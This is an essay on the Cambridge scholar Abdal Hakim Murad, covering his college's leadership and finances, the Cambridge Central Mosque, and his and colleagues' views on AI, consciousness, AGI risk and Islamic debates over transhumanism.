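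Applicants do not have to sign a creed, but Open Charities' *Cambridge Muslim College* gives the college's legal purpose as advancing Islam "in accordance with the beliefs and practices of the four recognised Sunni schools". This commitment to traditional Sunni Islam fits its founder's neo-traditionalism. The mix of seminaries on the diploma suggests that the college is most open to Sunnis of different traditions. It also has some friendly dealings with non-Sunnis, and the Ismaili Institute, a Shia body, has given books to its library.

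### Who runs the college

As dean, Murad guided the approach to teaching, while a principal managed the college. *Unity* mentions Michael Berdine as a former principal. In Cambridge Muslim College's *Appointment of New Principal*, Murad welcomed the psychologist Abdallah Rothman to the post and said that finding the right person had taken five years. Rothman resigned in June 2023 to concentrate on the psychology course. The historian Joel Hayward joined the next month as chief executive and left in 2024.

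After a review in 2024–25, the college divided the daily work between two people instead of appointing another chief executive to replace Hayward. The registrar, Yaseen Stoffberg, runs administration, finance and buildings. The theologian Ramon Harvey, as academic lead, is responsible for teaching and research. Both report to the dean and the trustees.

In practice this gave Murad two positions above them. He joined the board in January 2021 and was chairing it by 2023, and Cambridge Muslim College (2025) still called him "Founder & Dean" in its notice of that year's graduation. A board is supposed to supervise a college's senior officers, and its chairman was one of them, so any independent check on him had to come from the other trustees. He seems to have since given up the deanship, which is a better arrangement. The accounts he signed in December 2025 still refer to a dean, without naming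 one.

The college also depends heavily on its donors. In the year to August 2025 it received £1.88 million, of which £1.6 million came from donations and only £170,000 from teaching. It gives about 30 students a year roughly £6,000 each in financial help, or some £180,000 in total. It spent more than it received in each of the two previous years, but has since cut its spending and sold a property, and it hopes to build an endowment. A famous founder helps with raising money, and his successor may find it harder.

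### Building the mosque

In 2008, while the college was still a plan, Murad began the Cambridge Central Mosque project. The city's existing main mosque was too small for everyone who came to Friday prayers. The new one stands on Mill Road, east of the city centre. The city council approved the plans in 2012, and the mosque opened to worshippers in April 2019. It holds about 1,000 people and cost about £23 million.

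Murad led the trust behind the mosque, helped to raise the money and wanted the building to look at home in England. Marks Barfield, the London practice best known for the London Eye, designed it. They filled the prayer hall with timber columns that branch like trees and meet overhead in a lattice, which recalls both Islamic geometry and the fan vaulting of King's College Chapel. Keith Critchlow, an authority on sacred geometry, advised on the patterns, and Emma Clark designed the garden at the front.

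Thousands of people gave money, but the largest contributions came from abroad, chiefly from Turkey and also from Qatar. President Erdoğan of Turkey officially opened the mosque in December 2019. Murad told Ahmed that most funding for Islam in Britain comes from "overseas fundamentalist sources" and that British Muslims should mobilise their own resources. Turkey's official Islam is mainstream Sunni, so its gift does not contradict his criticism of fundamentalist funding. But the reliance on foreign donors is awkward given his call for self-funding, and it suggests that British Muslims would have struggled to pay for a building like this by themselves.

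Some residents objected to the plans, mainly because they feared traffic and a shortage of parking in the narrow streets nearby. The architects put a car park under the building. The English Defence League, a far-right street movement, also marched in Cambridge against the mosque. The finished building has been popular, and it reached the 2021 shortlist for the Stirling Prize, Britain's best-known architecture award. The college held its 2025 graduation in the mosque's hall.

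### High and low tech

Admirers often call the building Europe's first eco-mosque. It uses little energy for its size. Skylights make lamps unnecessary in the hall for much of the day, and thick insulation keeps the heat in. Heat pumps supply the heating and cooling, solar panels generate some of the electricity, and rainwater flushes the toilets and waters the garden.

Calling Cambridge Central Mosque Europe's first eco-mosque is fair if it means that it was among the first large mosques in Europe to make low energy use a central aim of the design. Taken literally, the claim is closer to publicity, because there is no agreed definition of an eco-mosque and other European mosques had solar panels before 2019. An old village mosque in Bosnia with stone walls and no heating probably uses less energy than any of these mosques. The Cambridge mosque's basement car park also required a good deal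 of concrete, whose manufacture releases a lot of carbon dioxide.

Murad discussed the mosque with the American environmental podcaster Joshua Spodek. In his summary of the conversation in episode *549*, Spodek says they both think technology is not the solution to environmental problems that many people believe it is, but that it can help when combined with low-tech measures and measures that need no technology. The mosque, for example, combines fairly advanced heat pumps with a simple window in the roof. Murad also spoke about eating less meat, which needs no equipment but does take some of the self-restraint that Ghazali recommends.

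The mosque fits a rule that a tool is acceptable when it serves a purpose people have already settled, but attributing this rule to Murad is an inference from the building, because Spodek reports only his agreement about the mix. Muslims knew what they needed for prayer long before anyone invented the heat pump, and the pump only keeps them warm while they pray. The mosque is also an easy case, because heat pumps do not change what worshippers want. The rule is much harder to apply to a smartphone, which may change what its owner wants.

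Murad also discussed with Spodek how people now have fewer sacred and natural places around them. "Nobody dislikes trees," in the words of the episode's summary, but many people see fewer of them than ever. The mosque offers them a garden and a hall of wooden trees. This is a more practical response to the loss than his lectures on modernity provide.

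## How he came to address AI and transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Its supporters look to gene editing, anti-ageing drugs and brain implants, and some hope to copy a person's mind onto a computer. The movement has grown along with Silicon Valley, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology it has links with leading figures at Google, PayPal and SpaceX.

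Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which might include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed fifty million people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Some researchers think AGI poses an existential risk because people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", has also defended transhumanism, so a person can fear advanced AI and still hope it will cure ageing.

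Murad came to AI and transhumanism through his college, which was holding conferences on AI several years before he said much about it in public.

### Templeton money and two conferences

The John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds research on science and religion, supported a research post at Cambridge Muslim College in AI, philosophy and theology. The college gave it to Yaqub Chaudhary, who had a doctorate in physics from Imperial College London. In AI and Faith's *Interview with Founding Expert Yaqub Chaudhary*, which seems to date from September 2020, he recalled watching the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The post came up about a year after the match.

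Chaudhary thought that AI researchers were reopening the oldest questions in philosophy about what makes the human intellect special. He worried that a computer can only work with what someone has turned into data, which reduces a person to measurements, preferences and purchases. He told his interviewer that he did not oppose AI, only the way companies use it to insert themselves into every part of life. He also warned religious writers against "pseudoscientific distractions" such as uploading minds and the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow.

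In September 2018 the college held a two-day conference at Trinity Hall, Cambridge. The call for papers, Cambridge Muslim College's *Science and Religion Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, gave the first day to AI and the second to consciousness. It invited Islamic accounts of the intellect for comparison with the models of intelligence that AI researchers were building. IbnMaghrebi later collected links to the talks in a social media thread, including one on emotions and the image of God and another called "Not Gizmos but Ghosts". A third, on whether AI could issue fatwas (Muslim jurists' opinions on points of law), proposed a Turing test for legal reasoning. In the original Turing test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its answers from a person's.

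Another conference followed at Robinson College on 4 May 2019, again with Templeton support. The announcement, Cambridge Muslim College's *Mind & World for Humans & Machines*, noted that recent progress had "renewed ambitions of attempting to develop artificial general intelligence". Chaudhary was the contact for the event and probably wrote the text, which uses several of his favourite terms. The college was discussing AGI six years before Murad named it as a threat. Murad had half an hour to open the day. The speakers after him included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Constantine Sandis, who discussed whether people have a right to an explanation of an AI system's decisions.

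### The 2018 welcome address

Murad's *Conference Welcome Address* at Trinity Hall lasted a little over nine minutes. The transcript is machine-generated and renders Avicenna as "epicenter" in one place and "Abba Sena" in another, so it is safe to quote only where the meaning is clear.

Murad spoke mainly as a host. He called himself "hardly qualified to pronounce" on the rival scientific theories and said the science would stay at the centre, with theology as a commentary on it. He wanted believers and scientists to discuss the same questions in two vocabularies, without either side claiming to have settled them. He also had a historical reason for holding the event in Cambridge, where medieval students had read Avicenna and the Cambridge Platonists of the seventeenth century were fascinated by the doctrine of a common soul they found in Averroes, the philosopher of Muslim Spain.

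Murad began his discussion of consciousness with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sees thoughts as only information-bearing events in the brain. Murad called this a "severe reductionism" and pointed out that many people, religious and secular, reject it because they seem to learn something by looking inward that no brain scan could show. He then said, "Consciousness certainly needs the brain." Taken literally, this would rule out a conscious computer. It would also mean that the dead cannot be conscious, but Ghazali describes their consciousness at length in the book Murad translated, so Murad was presumably talking only about living human beings.

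He added that Muslims have never agreed about consciousness either. He considered some of their medieval theories "irretrievably quaint" but thought others deserved restating. He noted that commentators on the Qur'an never settled how the ruh, or spirit, relates to the nafs, or self. The Qur'an says little about the ruh. God breathes it into Adam, and when people ask the Prophet what it is, God tells him to answer that it belongs to God's command and that they have only a little knowledge (17:85).

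A Muslim can conclude from this that engineers will never manufacture a ruh. It is harder to conclude that no machine will ever have one, since God would decide that. Murad's Ash'ari school leaves particular room for the possibility. Its classical theologians generally held that God creates life and awareness directly and can do so in matter of any structure. An Ash'ari who follows them has no reason to think silicon unsuitable, or to treat a machine's cleverness as a sign that it is aware.

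Murad then mentioned three ideas that Muslims have used to defend the reality of the mind. He gave each a sentence or two and applied none of them to machines.

### The flying man

Avicenna, the Persian philosopher and physician who died in 1037, asked his readers to imagine a man whom God creates in an instant, fully grown. The man floats in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. He sees, hears and feels nothing, and he has no memories. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he exists, but not that he has a hand, a heart or a brain. Avicenna concluded that the self is something other than the body.

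The last step is weak. Someone can know about the morning star without knowing that it is Venus. In the same way, the floating man might be aware of something his brain is doing without knowing that his brain is doing it. Murad claimed less than Avicenna. He presented the argument as proof that the mind can be itself in isolation from the senses, which follows more easily, provided the reader agrees about what the man would notice.

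The flying man settles very little about machine minds. If Avicenna is right, nobody could find a self by inspecting a chip, any more than by inspecting a brain. He believed that a body receives a soul when its physical make-up is fit for one, but his thought experiment does not show which bodies are fit. It even weakens a common argument against machine minds, that a program cannot have a mind because it has no senses, since the flying man is conscious without using any.

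### Knowledge by presence

The phrase "a name for Laurie" in the transcript is evidently *'ilm huduri*, knowledge by presence, an idea developed most by the twelfth-century Persian philosopher Suhrawardi. A man who believes it is raining has a mental representation of the rain, which can be wrong, but a man in pain needs no representation because the pain itself is there. Suhrawardi argued that people must also know themselves directly. If a man knew himself only through an image, he would have to recognise the image as his own, and he could do that only if he already knew himself.

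Murad said the principle establishes that the mind is real by accepting what experience supplies as a first-order truth. That is a fair reply to anyone who denies having experiences at all. Dennett would have answered that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, including how direct it is.

A computer that monitors its own temperature, or reports on its own calculations, does so through representations. By Suhrawardi's standard, those reports are evidence neither for nor against self-awareness, since a machine could in principle also have knowledge by presence, and nobody outside it could check. People can't check this in one another either, so they assume that others who are built like them and behave like them also feel as they do. They can't assume this of a machine on the same grounds, because it isn't built like them.

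### Intention

Murad's third idea was intention, which he called the moral core of human activity. He linked the hadith "actions are by intentions" with the work of Elizabeth Anscombe, a twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher. For Anscombe, an act is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. In one of her examples, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. His arm moves the same way whether he wants to kill the people inside or only wants his wages. Muslim jurists also apply the hadith to practical cases, so a person who goes without food all day has fasted only if he meant to.

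Whether a machine has intentions depends on which of these ideas one uses. A chess program attacks a bishop in order to win it, and AI systems that plan their work can give a reason for each step. If intention requires only acting for a goal, such systems have it. The hadith concerns people who will answer to God for what they meant, so it would cover a machine only if God judges machines, which is the point in dispute. The principle is more useful for deciding whom to blame when a machine causes harm, because people applying it must consider what the builders and users intended. Aku Visala spoke on the responsibility of artificial beings and their creators at the 2019 conference.

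Murad added that some Muslim theologians are so sceptical about the human self that they can seem "almost Buddhistic". They would reject the flying man thought experiment from the start. The address includes several Islamic views of machine minds, and Murad did not choose between them.

### From consciousness to existential threats

Over the next few years his attention moved from the nature of mind to the effects of technology on people. In his interview with The Thinking Muslim, apparently from around 2022, he described the metaverse, a shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting, as the next step beyond the artificial environment of the modern city. He expected it to bring stranger behaviour and more mental illness. He also called falling birth rates a sign that basic human functions were collapsing, and blamed a culture that encourages people to stay half asleep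 so that they keep buying.

IslamicFinanceGuru's *Existential Threats of Progress, the Modern Financial System, the Metaverse* (2023), an interview with Murad released that July, lists AI in its description alongside money and climate change. In December 2024 he discussed AI and social media at the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), a Malaysian think tank. KRI's *In Conversation with Shaykh Dr Abdal Hakim Murad* (2025) reports that the speakers asked whether tradition and faith can adapt to such changes and still matter. They wanted imams to engage closely with the changing world, and Murad focused on education as the way forward. He had given much the same answer about student loans and hospital wards when he founded the college.

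He has also given a lecture called "Islam and Transhumanism", which IbnMaghrebi lists as separate from the 2018 conference. Its date is uncertain, and no transcript seems to be in circulation. The title shows that he has addressed the subject directly, but it is not enough to reconstruct his argument.

### The Cambridge Forum keynote

His fullest known statement that mentions AGI is "Thriving Amidst Existential Risks", a keynote at the Cambridge Forum in the city's Guildhall on 3 and 4 September 2025. The organisers expected more than 300 business people, academics, charity workers and policymakers to attend discussions of AI, insurance technology and sustainable development. Cambridge Muslim College announced beforehand that Murad would offer "practical and theoretical therapies" for an age of anxiety.

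According to Cambridge Muslim College's report of the event (2025), he described six "symptoms" of the present condition. He called the first the Biopause, a decline in valuing human continuity, which probably refers to the falling birth rates he had mentioned before. The second and third, the Meaning Drought and Nature Deficiency Syndrome, also restate complaints from his earlier interviews. The fourth was the threat of artificial general intelligence. The fifth was the Wojak Complex, his name for the despair of the digital age, after a crude drawing of a sad bald man that internet users post to express loneliness or regret. The sixth was the paralysis of fatalism and apathy.

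Only AGI clearly belongs on a list of existential risks in the usual sense. A fall in births could in theory end humanity, but it would take centuries, and people could change their minds. Despair and lack of meaning are existential in the older sense of the word, since they concern whether life seems worth living. Murad used both senses at once. This suits a preacher, but it leaves unclear what he thinks AGI threatens. He may fear that machines will kill people or take their work, or that people will come to think of themselves as inferior machines, but the college's report does not specify.

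AGI seems to be the newest item on the list. Murad had been talking for years about lost meaning, lost nature and falling birth rates, and he added AGI as another symptom of the same illness. Chaudhary had advised religious writers to spend less time on futuristic claims and more on the technology that companies were already selling. Murad's choice to discuss AGI is easier to defend now than it would have been in 2020, because AI has become much more capable.

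For each symptom, Murad offered reminders from scripture and called for hope, resilience and balance. He quoted the American Sufi writer Charles Upton, who argues that people can face the "human and trans-human evil of these latter days" only if they understand that God, not any human power, is Lord of the worlds. Upton probably means evil from beyond the human world, such as Satan's, rather than transhumanism, but an audience at a technology conference could easily understand the phrase both ways.

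This remedy for fear could help someone who lies awake worrying about AGI, but it does not make a dangerous system safer. Murad cannot mean that believers should do nothing and leave the matter to God, because he counts fatalism among the symptoms. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet advises a man to tie up his camel and then trust in God. The college's report does not describe the equivalent precaution for AGI.

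Murad does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation, on a pause in building more powerful systems, or on technical safety, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. No statement of his on AI from 2026 seems to be widely known. His alarm about AGI does not show which policies he would favor, because it is consistent with both support for a pause and a belief that the real work is spiritual.

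Chaudhary has been more specific in an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. *The Future and the Artificial* (Chaudhary, 2024) argues that a good future from an Islamic perspective is one in which individuals and communities can still say no to AI in their institutions, products and services. Chaudhary had left the college by then, and the essay is evidence only of his own view.

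### Ghandour's case for transhumanism

Most Muslim writers on transhumanism are sceptical of it. In *Immortality on Earth* (2017), Mobayed set out the difficulties of reconciling it with Islam. He relied on the Qur'an's statement that God created human beings in the "best of forms" (95:4), and objected to Bostrom's description of human nature as "half-baked". Syed Mustafa Ali, who had spoken at the college's 2019 conference, drew on decolonial thought in *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024) to criticise the philosopher Roy Jackson's proposal for an Islamic contribution to transhumanism. Ali saw the proposal as a form of assimilation.

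Ali Ghandour, a theologian at the University of Hamburg, sides with Jackson in *Beyond Muslim Concerns About Transhumanism* (2025). He argues that aims such as ending disease, enhancing human abilities and even achieving immortality are not fundamentally incompatible with Muslim theology. He directs his argument at Mobayed and three other critics, not at Murad.

Ghandour starts by reading the Qur'an's accounts of creation, miracles and the afterlife as myths, by which he means stories that give a community its values and its picture of the world. He thinks their truth depends on their coherence and their meaning to believers, and he does not expect them to match historical or scientific facts. He therefore argues that the creation of Adam cannot prove that human nature is fixed. Evolution shows that it has changed over millions of years, and Ghandour thinks no Muslim theology can be credible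 unless it accepts this. He sees transhumanism as continuing, with better tools, the self-improvement that began when people first used fire, clothing and medicinal plants.

He finds support in Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a theologian who died in 1210. Razi held that a text alone never gives certainty, because its meaning depends on how people have passed on the language and on whether a word is metaphorical. He also held that when scripture seems to contradict a conclusive rational proof, the reader must reinterpret the scripture. Razi is a clever choice because he was a leading Ash'ari, and neo-traditionalists such as Murad want to revive that tradition. But Razi was discussing conflicts with conclusive proofs. He did not conclude that paradise and the resurrection are myths, and no finding about human evolution shows that they are.

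Finally, Ghandour points out that Muslims have always longed for what transhumanists want. The inhabitants of paradise never fall ill or die, and the prophets have powers that other people lack. He suggests that earlier generations placed these hopes in the next world because they had no technology to pursue them in this one. However, a wish can appear in a sacred story without being presented as good. In the Qur'an, it is Satan who offers Adam immortality, tempting him with the "tree of eternity" (20:120).

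Ghandour and Murad are closer on evolution than their conclusions suggest. Bouzenita, whom Ghandour criticizes, rejects evolution outright, while Murad draws on evolutionary biology to argue that modern life does not suit a brain formed among hunter-gatherers. Ghandour can rightly reply that if human nature has always been changing, there is no reason to treat the Stone Age as the standard. But past change does not make any particular change good, so evolution does not justify transhumanism either. Murad needs the fitra, the disposition God gave human beings, to decide which changes to refuse, and Ghandour would ask how anyone knows what it contains.

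Ghandour also deliberately leaves out social and economic objections, which make up much of Murad's complaint about technology. Murad blames companies that profit from envy and unease. Someone could accept all of Ghandour's theology and still not want those companies to sell brain implants.

Murad and Ghandour disagree most deeply about the afterlife. If paradise is a myth in Ghandour's sense, a society that conquered ageing would be fulfilling an ancient hope. But if it is a real place that people reach only by dying, that society would be delaying the meeting with God for which Ghazali thought life was a preparation. It would also encourage what Ghazali called "long hope", the assumption that there is always more time to repent. Ghandour establishes that some Muslim theology can accommodate transhumanism, but to persuade Murad he would first have to convince him to read the Qur'an's account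 of the next life as myth. Murad is unlikely to accept that reading, since he chose to translate Ghazali's book on death and the afterlife.
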